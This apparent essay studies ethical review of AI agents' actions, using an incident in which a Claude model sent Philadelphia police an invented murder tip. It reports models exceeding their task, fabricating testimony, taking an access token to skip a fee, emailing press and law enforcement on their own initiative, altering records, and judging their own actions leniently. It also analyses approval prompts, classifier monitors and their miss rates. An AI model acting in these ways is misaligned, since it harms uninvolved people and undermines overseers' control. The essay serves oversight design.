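At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about a real killing through a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia Police Department website. The model claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description of a perpetrator. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the contact fields empty.

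In an automated test, the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), an ABC News story carried by 102.5 The Bone, reports that the model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, typing in personal data or making any "destructive" submission. Anthropic acknowledged that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

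"Destructive" was the only word in the instructions that might have covered the tip, and it most naturally means deleting or damaging something. An invented sighting could harm an investigation, or a man whom a detective thought matched the description, without damaging anything on the website, and the instructions did not mention harms of that sort. The ban on personal data may even have made matters slightly worse, because if the model obeyed it by leaving the contact fields empty, the police were less likely to discover that there was no witness.

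Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, ten weeks after the model sent it, and stopped the test the same day. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company had been reviewing old test transcripts since July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving "lower-risk" ones like this until last. The police say the company told them on 7 October. Anthropic, in a note in its report, gives the date as 8 October and says it told them as soon as its technical review was complete. Officers then found the tip in the website's records. The department's system had marked the notification email as spam, and no investigator had seen it.

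The police called the delay "unacceptable". They also said that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Fortune, 2026). The department credited its own vetting with limiting the damage. But it still considered the incident serious because an AI system made up a sighting and passed it off "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide" (Landymore, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, 2026).

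Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among several incidents that, in the company's view, had minimal real-world impact. The company thinks Claude was "only" producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. It attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. That explanation fits the tip poorly, because no restriction was blocking the model.

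Anthropic's instructions were a list of categories, and they didn't stop the tip. The retailer's list would have worked better because it includes any message to a police force, but only if the software recognised the recipient. The site's address ends in .com, so a filter for government addresses would have let the form through, and recognising the recipient would have required reading the page.

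The tip was one short message that cost nothing, so a threshold would have missed it. A threshold might have helped with another incident from the same period, in which Anthropic's agents submitted twenty incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form. Novaknown reports that nineteen were submitted in August, so a limit of, say, five submissions a month to any one organisation would have stopped most of them.

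Whether an action counts as novel also depends on how the software describes it. If the software had sorted forms by recipient, the first one sent to a police force would have stood out. But this test used random websites, so nearly every page was new in some way and the trigger would have fired constantly. If the software had only counted form submissions, the tip would probably have looked routine.

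Doubt would not have triggered a review either, because no person was watching and, if Anthropic is right that the model regarded the text as example content, the model had nothing to be unsure about. A related test shows that people can't rely much on a model's understanding of its own situation. Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step, but several times Claude submitted them because it expected another confirmation page. An approval step in the software that sends the form would have stopped those submissions, whatever the model expected.

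The remaining criterion is whether an action affects people who never agreed to it. This would have been the clearest reason to review the tip, because the victim's family, the detectives and anyone who might match a description had no dealings with Anthropic's test. It would also have triggered review earliest. The test had a model perform invented tasks on strangers' live websites, and a reviewer could have questioned that before the first run, without foreseeing that the model would reach a page about a murder. By contrast, the Common Rule's definitions would probably not have required review of any part of the test, because Anthropic was collecting information about a model rather than living individuals.

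Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the cases it described in tests, and has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it knows that its monitoring works reliably. The second measure is more reassuring, because tools that block known cases may not block the next one, which could easily involve an action that no list mentions. In another of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. A rule that sends payments to review would not cover this action, because the agent made no payment.

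### An agent that finds apparent fraud

The Philadelphia tip was false, and the model had no moral purpose in sending it. Review is harder when the agent may be right. Suppose the retailer has a second agent that checks and pays suppliers' invoices. It notices fourteen invoices from a haulage firm, totalling £137,200. Each is for £9,800, just below the £10,000 at which payments need a second signature. The agent finds no record of deliveries, and the firm's registered address is the home of the retailer's purchasing manager. The agent proposes emailing the invoices to a regulator.

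This looks like fraud, but the agent has seen only part of the company. The haulage firm may belong to the manager's sister. The directors may have approved the arrangement on paper years ago, and the drivers may record deliveries in a book at the depot. If so, the email would accuse two innocent people of a crime, and they might spend months clearing their names.

The email needs review under the list because it goes to a regulator, and under the novelty criterion because the agent has never written to one. The rule about people who never agreed also applies, at least to the sister. The threshold is the only criterion the email doesn't meet, because an email costs nothing. Most organisations could catch this action with a fairly simple set of triggers.

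The fifteenth invoice is more difficult. If the agent does not send the email, it will go on with its job and pay the haulage firm another £9,800. Suppliers are not on the list, the amount is below the limit for a second signature, the firm has agreed to deal with the company, and fourteen earlier payments have made this one familiar. A clerk could raise a doubt, but no clerk has compared the invoices, so only the agent's own concern could send this payment to review.

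### Whether the agent's own concern should count

The fifteenth invoice is the best argument for letting an agent's moral concern trigger a review. An agent may read every invoice, contract and email in a department, which no employee has time to do, so it will sometimes be the only one able to notice a wrong. Asking a person to look is a small burden compared with a fraud or a false accusation. It also gives the agent a better option than acting on the concern itself, which it may do if it has no proper way to raise it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that when Opus 4 encountered serious wrongdoing in tests and had been told to act boldly, it often did, for example by locking users out of systems or emailing the press and law enforcement.

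The first objection to having models report people to the authorities is that models make mistakes. O'Reilly's *whistle blowing models* praises Anthropic for publishing such findings but opposes the practice because false alarms harm real people. The system card also warns that this kind of intervention can misfire when an agent has incomplete or misleading information. When the O'Reilly article appeared, its author knew of the behaviour only from research. The Philadelphia tip had a different cause, but it showed that a model can send invented testimony to real police.

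A human whistleblower usually risks a job and friendships, which discourages weak accusations, but an AI agent risks nothing by making one. If the same model works at a thousand companies and mistakes the normal practices of family businesses for fraud, it will make the same false accusation at every family business among them.

These objections are strong against an agent that contacts a regulator by itself, but weaker against one that only sends the case to a reviewer, because the reviewer can ask the directors about the haulage firm before anyone outside hears of it. Still, a colleague who learns that the system flagged the purchasing manager may never fully trust her again, and people tend to give a computer's warning more weight than it deserves. Reviewers should therefore keep these cases confidential until they have checked the facts.

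People can also game the trigger. A rival could send the company forged invoices, hoping that the agent will accuse the manager. A company that doesn't want to know about irregularities in its accounts can tell its agent to ignore them. If developers reward models for raising concerns, the models may learn to raise many, including about tasks that are just tedious. A manager can argue that an invoice must be fine because the agent didn't raise a concern about it.

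Anthropic has published case studies in which models pursued their own motives against a user's instructions, including by altering records, mislabelling a transcript and steering a human co-worker. An agent convinced of the manager's guilt could present only the documents that support its view, possibly without intending to deceive. The reviewer should look at the full invoices and the supplier's file as well as the agent's summary.

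On balance, an agent's concern should be enough to open a case and hold the payment, and should never count as approval for the agent's own report. The rule for the invoice agent might read as follows:

> If the agent has reason to think that a payment is part of a fraud, it must not make it. It sends its reason and the relevant documents to the head of internal audit, or to the chair of the board if the concern involves internal audit. It must not contact anyone outside the company about the matter.

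The choice of recipient matters because an ordinary approval process would send the question to the person responsible for purchasing, who in this case is the suspect. The law may also settle part of the matter. Banks in many countries must report suspected money laundering and may not warn the customer, so a reviewer at a bank could not withhold a report out of sympathy.

Under this rule, if the head of audit and the chair are both involved in the fraud, they will suppress the agent's concern and the regulator won't hear of it. Someone who thinks this is common would give agents more freedom. But an agent that could go outside the company whenever it distrusted its reviewers would be acting on judgement that nobody had checked, and the fourteen invoices show how convincing incomplete evidence can be. An employee who sees the agent's concern and the company's failure to act can still go to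 the regulator, and can first go to the depot and ask to see the book.

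## Who applies the criteria, and how many cases reviewers can handle

Software can apply some of the retailer's triggers by itself, but others require judgement, such as deciding whether a letter makes a claim about someone who never agreed to deal with the agent. The user who set the task, an automated classifier, the agent itself or a trained member of staff could make that judgement. They differ in how much they can find out about an action and in whether they benefit from letting it through.

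### Four possible screeners

The user usually knows best what a task is for. A manager who asked an agent to chase a late delivery would see at once if an email were going to the wrong haulier. But each question from the agent also holds up the delivery the manager wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since people tend to overrate their own care. One interviewee complained of losing the speed agents are supposed to bring, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

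The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, automatically approve all of its actions in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom.

In the survey, 61.7% of practitioners would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 76.6% look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These habits mainly protect the user and the user's employer. That is natural for people working on code, but someone who screens letters to customers has to think about the customers.

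Users may also lack the information they need to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may not be in the action itself, as with the £10 letter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had chosen to approve everything automatically. In 31 cases, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

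A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, here actions to allow and actions to stop. It can check every action and does not get tired. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that uses a language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool requests, and applies more than twenty rules against actions such as sending internal data outside the company or changing shared resources that the agent didn't create. Its decision depends largely on whether the user authorised the action. The programming tool Cursor has a similar classifier, described by Gomes and McPeak in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, which also checks whether an action is "justified by what the user asked the agent to do". The £10 letter passes that test easily, because the retailer asked for cheap settlements. The retailer could give a classifier a different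 question and a table of recent offers, but the published error rates might not apply to that version.

A company that sells a classifier loses customers if the classifier interrupts them too often. Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption. OpenAI reports that its automated reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions its coding agent referred to it, and lists this as a measure of usability. These rates may be appropriate, since most actions are harmless, but an approval rate doesn't show whether the reviewer approved actions it should have blocked.

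The agent may be the only one to notice a wrong, but it is a poor judge of its own actions. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions for risk or correctness. The models often rated an action as safer when the conversation showed it as something they had just done than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one test, this made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction. Simply telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. The retailer should therefore start a new conversation whenever it asks a model about a letter.

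Models also differ a lot in when they ask for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight models on tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments, and compared each model's answers with recorded human decisions. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons. Some tended to act when they were right little more than half the time, while others still tended to ask at 90%, and a model's size did not predict how readily it asked. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores agents on how many of their questions are relevant and how many of a task's real gaps they ask about. No model it tested did consistently well on both.

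Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. This is more encouraging, but Anthropic trains Claude to pause when it is unsure what the user wants, and that training may not make it pause when a user clearly wants something unfair.

A trained member of staff can look up other customers' offers or telephone the depot, and can come from outside the team that wants the letter sent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that whoever oversees an agent should have the expertise to evaluate its output and not benefit from approving it. At the retailer, this would rule out a complaints manager whose bonus depends on low payments. The reviewer would still work for the retailer, and might not want to be known for expensive decisions. Staff are also much slower than software, so in practice a classifier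 has to choose most of their cases, and users and the agent can add others that raise concerns.

### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

The fullest comparison of users with a classifier comes from Anthropic, which sells one. In August 2026, the company made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. In this mode, a classifier decides on actions that users previously had to approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the evidence for the change.

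The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

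The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, so having the same testers check the commands it allowed would have added very little.

People also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline in people's performance is usually called approval fatigue, meaning that people who have approved many harmless requests stop reading the next one carefully. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation for the missed commands, because even fresh testers missed about five in six.

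Anthropic found a similar pattern in ordinary use, where users refuse only 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work. This gap doesn't prove that users approve prompts carelessly, since most commands are harmless and people may reject a plan just because they would prefer another approach. Still, it suggests that users push back when they have something worth reading.

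The company also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. The model scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Nobody assigned users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages describe only flagged sessions, and harm must be much rarer among all sessions.

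Anthropic built the classifier, chose the measures, and benefits when customers leave its agent running for hours. The testers had no stake in the code, so an engineer looking after a live database might have been more careful. Most importantly for ethical review, the study measured danger to computers and data. A clerk might spot a cruel sentence in a letter more easily than a programmer spots a dangerous command, but the classifier has no rule against unfair offers.

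In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constantly asking people for confirmation doesn't keep them safe. He notes that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent verification of Anthropic's claims about attacks through hidden instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

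People did much better in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action individually stopped 59.6% of these. They read descriptions in plain language, and more than a third of the requests they saw deserved a refusal, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that people read more carefully when they regularly find something wrong.

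### The base-rate problem

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a week, and 10 of them need ethical review. The number of cases a filter sends to reviewers depends on its false alarm rate (the share of harmless actions it stops) and its miss rate (the share of actions needing review that it lets through).

The classifier that Anthropic described in March 2026 has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no answer and leans towards blocking. A slower stage then reconsiders the actions the filter blocked and releases most of them. The fast filter alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. With both stages, the false alarm rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%.

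At these rates, the fast filter would stop 849 of the 9,990 harmless actions and about 9 of the 10 that matter. The two stages together would stop 40 harmless actions and about 8 that matter. The table assumes a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each case.

| | No filter | Fast filter only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to reviewers | 10,000 | 858 | 48 |
| Cases that matter among them | 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
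| Share of cases that matter | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 92 | 1 in 6 |
| Reviewer time | 2,500 hours | 215 hours | 12 hours |

If each reviewer works 35 hours a week, the fast filter would need six full-time reviewers, while the two-stage filter would need a third of one reviewer's time. The fast filter would take about 200 more hours and send reviewers one more case that matters. That could be worth the time if the case is a false accusation of murder, but it would be absurd for a £50 goodwill payment.

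The larger pile is also harder to review well. If reviewers catch 80% of the wrongs in a pile of 48 cases, they stop 6.6 wrongs. If they catch only half after reading hundreds of false alarms, they stop 4.7, even though the fast filter sent them more wrongs to find. Even with a false alarm rate of 8.5%, reviewers here would find nothing wrong in 91 of every 92 cases.

These figures are only an illustration, because the rates come from different datasets. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool requests by its employees, but measured misses on just 52 real cases of its agent overstepping. With so few cases, the measured miss rate of 17% is imprecise, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. A filter for ethical wrongs would have its own error rates, probably higher at first.

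How well a filter works also depends on how common wrongs are. If 100 of the 10,000 actions needed review, the two-stage filter would send reviewers 123 cases, of which 83 needed it, and they would rarely feel they were wasting their time. So the retailer needs to estimate how common wrongs are before it can judge a filter, and it can do this by having someone read a random sample of unreviewed letters.

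### When a review is worth its cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju give a rule for when an agent should hand a decision to a person. The agent should ask when the probability of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, is greater than the burden of taking up the person's time. For example, if an error is four times as bad as taking up that time, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure of being right.

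This rule treats the person's answer as correct and leaves out the cost of waiting for it. A real reviewer may miss a wrong, and a customer may be waiting for the letter. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, and *C* the chance that the reviewer catches the wrong. Let *T* be the cost of the reviewer's time and *D* the cost of delay. Without review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With review, the wrongs that the reviewer misses still do harm, so the expected loss is *p* × (1 − *C*) × *L*, and there is also *T* + *D* to pay. Review is worthwhile if the second total is lower than the first, which simplifies to:

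> *p* × *C* × *L* > *T* + *D*

Suppose the filter stops a letter that blames a courier for a broken table. A false accusation would cost the courier £500 in lost work. Reviewing the letter costs £7, made up of £6 for fifteen minutes of the reviewer's time and £1 for the delay. If one in six stopped letters is wrong, as with the two-stage filter, a reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong ones prevents an expected loss of £67 per letter, far more than the review costs.

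Whether a review is worth its cost depends partly on how tired the reviewer is. Anthropic's testers were not doing this kind of review, but their detection rates show how large the effect of fatigue can be. At 17%, their rate early in a session, the review avoids £14 of expected loss, which is £7 more than it costs. At 5%, their rate after 50 prompts, it avoids only £4, which is less than it costs. The possible harm to the courier is the same in both cases, so the retailer should give the letter to a rested reviewer or give reviewers fewer harmless letters, rather than send the letter unread.

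The loss has to include losses to people outside the company, such as the courier. It should also include losses in later cases that the decision will affect. Paying a polite customer £10 instead of £60 costs her £50. On the same assumptions, a good reviewer avoids an expected loss of £6.67, just under the £7 that the review costs, so checking such a letter isn't worthwhile if only her case is counted. But if the reviewer's decision changes what the agent offers the next thousand polite customers, the loss is £50,000 and the review is worthwhile.

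The rule's inputs are mostly guesses, and it leaves out the harm a reviewer does by stopping a good action. It also adds the retailer's costs to the courier's losses, as if saving the retailer money could make up for wronging the courier. It helps decide where reviewers should spend their time, but it can't show that a wrong is acceptable just because checking for it would be expensive.

It also treats each case separately, although every case a reviewer reads leaves less attention for the next. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 proposed actions by a coding agent, most of them deliberately difficult. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 cases, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case, to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer had to check all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through.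 When a filter sent only the riskiest 64% for review, the figure fell to 42%, even though some dangerous actions then went unreviewed. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed decline, so the simulation shows that extra review can backfire, but not how many cases a real person can review reliably.

Turan also had a language model label the actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The cautious one called 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Real reviewers may differ less than these invented ones, but they will not always agree about fairness either. The retailer can't measure how many wrongs they catch until it has decided what counts as a wrong.

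It could then find how many cases its reviewers can handle well in a day by planting letters it knows are wrong, a check that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends for oversight generally. If a reviewer catches nine in ten of the planted letters among the first twenty cases of the day but only half after that, the limit is about twenty cases, or five hours of reading. The two-stage filter's 48 cases would then take one reviewer two and a half days a week. The fast filter's 858 would need nearly nine full-time reviewers instead of the six calculated from hours alone.

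### The argument from volume

Numbers like these lead some people to conclude that organisations should stop asking for approval of single actions. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Agents propose more actions than people have time to judge.
2. People who have to judge too many actions start approving them out of habit.
3. Approval out of habit protects nobody, and it makes the organisation believe that someone has checked.
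4. Limits set in advance need a person's attention once, and software can then apply them to every action without tiring.
5. Organisations should therefore replace case-by-case approval with limits set in advance, and people should check the limits.

*The Authority Gap*, from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, defends this conclusion for aerospace and defence companies and recommends auditing the rules that govern agents "rather than individual transactions". Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* supports the third premise, calling approval in Claude Code a formality. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* agrees that approval of individual actions is "already showing strain", but the alternatives it lists keep people involved, for example by having them review a plan before the agent carries it out.

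The first premise holds for an agent that writes thousands of letters but not for one that writes five a week. Anthropic's study supports the second, at least for programmers. The third is slightly too strong, because the testers stopped six commands that the classifier would have allowed. But its point about false confidence is good, since participants in Yan's experiment reported a high degree of control under every arrangement, including the one in which they let the most overreach through.

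That arrangement directly tested the fourth premise. Before the simulated day began, 35 participants wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each category, they chose whether the agent could always act, must ask or could never act. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than participants who approved every action individually. The main reason was that 114 of their 140 rules required the agent to ask, so most of the decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that the agent asked about. Yan's study can't explain why they approved more readily than the other participants did.

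The "never" rules stopped all 31 overreaching actions they covered, but they also stopped 11 actions that the task required. The experiment is therefore better evidence against leaving users to write their own limits than against limits in general. The participants had four broad categories and little time, and they did not know what the agent would ask for. Reviewers with a hundred old letters to work from could write narrower limits, such as the retailer's standing approval for goodwill payments, and might be more willing to commit to them.

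Defenders of case-by-case review reply that the second premise is about people who see many requests, nearly all of them harmless. People who see a few well-chosen cases may still consider them carefully. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans, and 63.6% of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they examine unexpected requests more closely. Limits also can't settle cases that nobody foresaw, such as that of the neighbour who may have cracked the table leg.

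However, reviewers don't necessarily pay attention to a case just because such cases are rare. Each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command, a line of code in the middle of other work, and most approved it even early in a session. A reviewer who gets the letter, the customer's history and fifteen minutes to think should do better, although the study can't show by how much. Giving reviewers fewer cases also helps only if the cases are well chosen, because reviewers never see the ones that the filter misses.

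The volume of actions is a convincing reason not to have people review routine ones or to ask busy users to screen them, but it doesn't justify removing people from the review of unusual cases. The retailer can let software enforce the limits on ordinary payments and send perhaps fifty cases a week to someone outside the complaints team. If that number grows to several hundred, the retailer should improve the filter or the limits before asking the reviewer to read faster.

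## Levels of review for more and less serious cases

The fifty or so cases a week that reach the retailer's reviewer will need different amounts of attention. One might be a thank-you note that set off a trigger by accident, and another might be a message accusing a courier of theft. Levels of review let an organisation assign more people and time to more serious cases. Research ethics boards and hospital ethics services both work this way, though they choose the level differently.

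### Exempt, expedited and full-board review

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) contains the current Common Rule, which has three levels for research on human beings.

| | Exempt | Expedited | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | Eight categories, such as anonymous surveys and taste tests | Minimal-risk research on a government list, and minor changes to approved studies | All other research under the rule |
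| Who decides | The rule names nobody | The chair, or an experienced member whom the chair picks | The board, at a meeting |
| How many people | No minimum | One is enough | A majority of members, including a nonscientist |
| What they may do | Declare the study exempt | Approve or require changes | Approve, require changes or refuse |

Exempt research may still have to meet conditions. If a survey records names alongside answers that could damage someone's reputation, the board must do a "limited" review to check that the researchers will protect people's privacy. The rule also exempts some harmless experiments, such as asking adults to divide a small sum of cash with someone else. The adults must agree beforehand to take part, and researchers may mislead them only if they have agreed to that too. An economist who sent real customers £10 or £60 at random could not use this exemption, because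 the customers would not know they were in an experiment.

The government list for expedited review has exclusions. For example, it includes some drug studies, but according to Oregon State University's summary, research on a marketed drug does not qualify if it significantly increases the drug's risks. A reviewer who thinks a listed study carries more than minimal risk can send it to the full board, but the board's records must then include the reviewer's reasons.

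*Use of Expedited Review Procedures* (2003), guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), confirms that an expedited reviewer has all the board's powers except the power to refuse a study. If the reviewer and the researcher can't agree on changes, only a board meeting can turn the study down. The rule gives no reason for this, but a refusal can end a project that took a year to prepare, so it makes sense to require more than one person's objection. However, one person's approval is enough to start the study, so the arrangement protects researchers from a harsh reviewer better than it protects participants from a lenient one. That is tolerable when the risk really is minimal, and the board must also tell its other members what the reviewer has approved.

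A full board can review a study without all its members present. On a board of five, three members can hold a meeting, and two votes can approve a study. One of the three must be a nonscientist, but the member from outside the institution need not attend. A board that refuses a study must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. The institution's officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve a study without the board.

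### Seriousness and urgency

Under the Common Rule, expedited review is a simpler procedure for low-risk research. The rule sets no deadline for it, and a low-risk study on the list of eligible research qualifies regardless of how urgent it is. Apart from special rules for emergencies, a risky study still needs review by the full board, even if it has to start on Monday.

An organisation that borrows the word for its agents will probably confuse its staff, because seriousness and urgency are separate scales. Seriousness is how much harm a wrong decision could do and how hard the harm would be to repair. Urgency is how soon reviewers must decide before delay itself does harm. The retailer's agents could propose actions in all four combinations:

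| | Can wait | Cannot wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Less serious** | Change the greeting in letters to customers | Offer a customer tomorrow's last delivery slot before bookings close at 5 p.m. |
| **More serious** | Report a customer's unpaid balance to a credit agency | Warn 400 buyers tonight that their bunk beds may collapse |

If the retailer ranked cases on a single scale from "low priority" to "high priority", it would get at least one of these wrong. It would send the delivery slot to a committee because the decision is urgent, or give the credit report only a brief review because nobody is waiting for it. A single scale also gives proposers a reason to invent deadlines if a deadline gets them a lighter review.

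The scales are not completely independent. Delay makes some cases more serious, and a thorough review takes time that an urgent case may not allow. The bunk-bed warning has both problems. If it is right, waiting until Monday could injure a child, and if it is wrong, 400 families will take beds apart unnecessarily and the manufacturer may lose its business. The decision is no easier on a short deadline, so the retailer needs its best reviewers available that evening.

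### How hospitals choose between a consultant, a team and a committee

A hospital ethics service can send one consultant, a small team or a whole committee. *Ethics Consultation*, a primer by Fox, Berkowitz and colleagues for the US Veterans Health Administration, advises services to keep all three options and choose for each case. It recommends using one consultant only if the case is very straightforward and the consultant is very proficient, because nobody else is there to notice the consultant's biases. A committee, typically of 6 to 20 people, suits difficult cases that may set a precedent or end up in court or in the news. But it takes a lot of staff time, it can intimidate families, and its members may each leave the hard thinking to the others. A small team is a compromise between the two. Even a straightforward case usually takes several hours, and a complex one can take 20 or more.

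The primer sets response times separately from these choices. A consultant should reply to the person asking within one business day for a routine request and on the same day for an urgent one. Still, the primer lists speed as an advantage of a single consultant and describes committees as poorly suited to rapid response, so urgency can affect who takes a case in practice.

The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) publishes the professional standard for healthcare ethics consultation. An earlier revision recommended adapting the consultation model to the situation, according to Relias Media's *ASBH task force develops revision to the core competencies*. The public draft of ASBH's *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants, 3rd ed* no longer supports consultation by the full committee. It keeps the committee for settling certain disputes, such as when a family asks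 for treatment that the care team considers inappropriate. The draft also tells hospitals to write down which cases go to an individual and which to a team.

Many hospitals don't choose a level of review case by case. *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) reports a national survey from 2017 and 2018. Among hospitals that had handled at least one case in the past year, 65.1% generally used a small team, 18.6% an individual and 16.3% the full committee. Only 20.5% used all three, and 40.8% handled every case the same way. Individuals took 39.8% of cases in hospitals with at least 500 beds, but 19.1% in those with fewer than 100, so the size of the hospital seems to matter considerably, whatever the case is about. Handling every case the same way can be reasonable when there are few of them. The median small hospital with an ethics service had one case a year,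 and the median large one had 32. A company whose agents produce five cases a year could likewise send them all to a panel, but the retailer, with fifty a week, has to sort them.

Reviewers also have to sort cases before they know much about them. The ASBH draft warns that cases are often more complex than they first seem, because the person asking may leave out facts or other people's views, so consultants should generally decline to give a quick informal opinion on a current patient. One solution is to start with a single conversation. In Germany, according to *Experiences with remote ethics consultation*, talking once with a consultant settles some requests, while others go on to a structured discussion with several participants.

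The American Medical Association makes clear that nobody has to accept ethics consultants' advice, so a hospital's choice of review level mostly affects how many people think about a case. An institutional review board's levels also affect what reviewers may do. An AI agent works for an organisation that wants its tasks finished, so review levels for its actions need to specify both who reviews them and what those reviewers may do.

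### Three levels for agents' actions

The scheme below combines the two models. No organisation has tested it, and the numbers in the examples that follow are invented.

| | Log only | One trained reviewer | Panel with an outside member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Software, using rules that reviewers wrote | Someone outside the team that wants the action | A trained reviewer, someone who knows the work and someone with no other tie to the company |
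| Evidence required | Recipient, kind of action, amount and running total | The full action, the original documents, a list of the people it affects and similar past cases | The reviewer's evidence, a sample of similar actions, a forecast of how many will follow and a statement from or for the people affected |
| Power to refuse | None; software can only hold the action and send it to a reviewer | Can refuse a single action, with written reasons; the proposer may appeal to the panel | Can refuse a single action or a whole kind |
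| What moves a case up | A trigger, a total above its limit, or a wrong that someone finds in a sample | Serious or lasting harm, a new question of principle, a large total, or the reviewer's own doubt | Nothing, as this is the highest level |
| What moves a case down | Nothing, as this is the lowest level | A standing approval that covers later cases | A ruling that a single reviewer can apply to later cases |

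An action that triggers review goes to one reviewer first. The reviewer can release the thank-you note in a minute, and can handle the letter blaming a courier by looking at the delivery photographs. The first credit report goes to the panel because it could stop a customer from getting a mortgage. If the panel decides that the agent may report only undisputed debts over £200, and only after two warnings, a single reviewer can check later reports against that ruling.

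Unlike the Common Rule, the scheme lets one reviewer refuse an action. Refusing a letter sets the retailer back much less than refusing a study sets back a scientist, and the agent can write another letter in seconds. Refusal can still hurt someone, such as a customer who was about to get a refund, so the reviewer must give reasons and the proposer can appeal. Refusing a whole kind of action is more like refusing a study because it could shut down part of a department, so the panel must decide.

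The panel's outside member must be present for every decision, which the Common Rule does not require. As under the Common Rule, however, the retailer's managers may drop an action that the panel approved but may not go ahead with one that it refused. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* for a similar veto over military uses of research, with thresholds set in advance, collective decisions and a right of appeal. Many companies will not give an outsider a vote that can stop their business. A weaker version would let the directors overrule the panel if they sign a written explanation, much as physicians should explain why they did not follow an ethics consultant's advice. Some directors would sign any explanation, but others would hesitate to sign a bad one.

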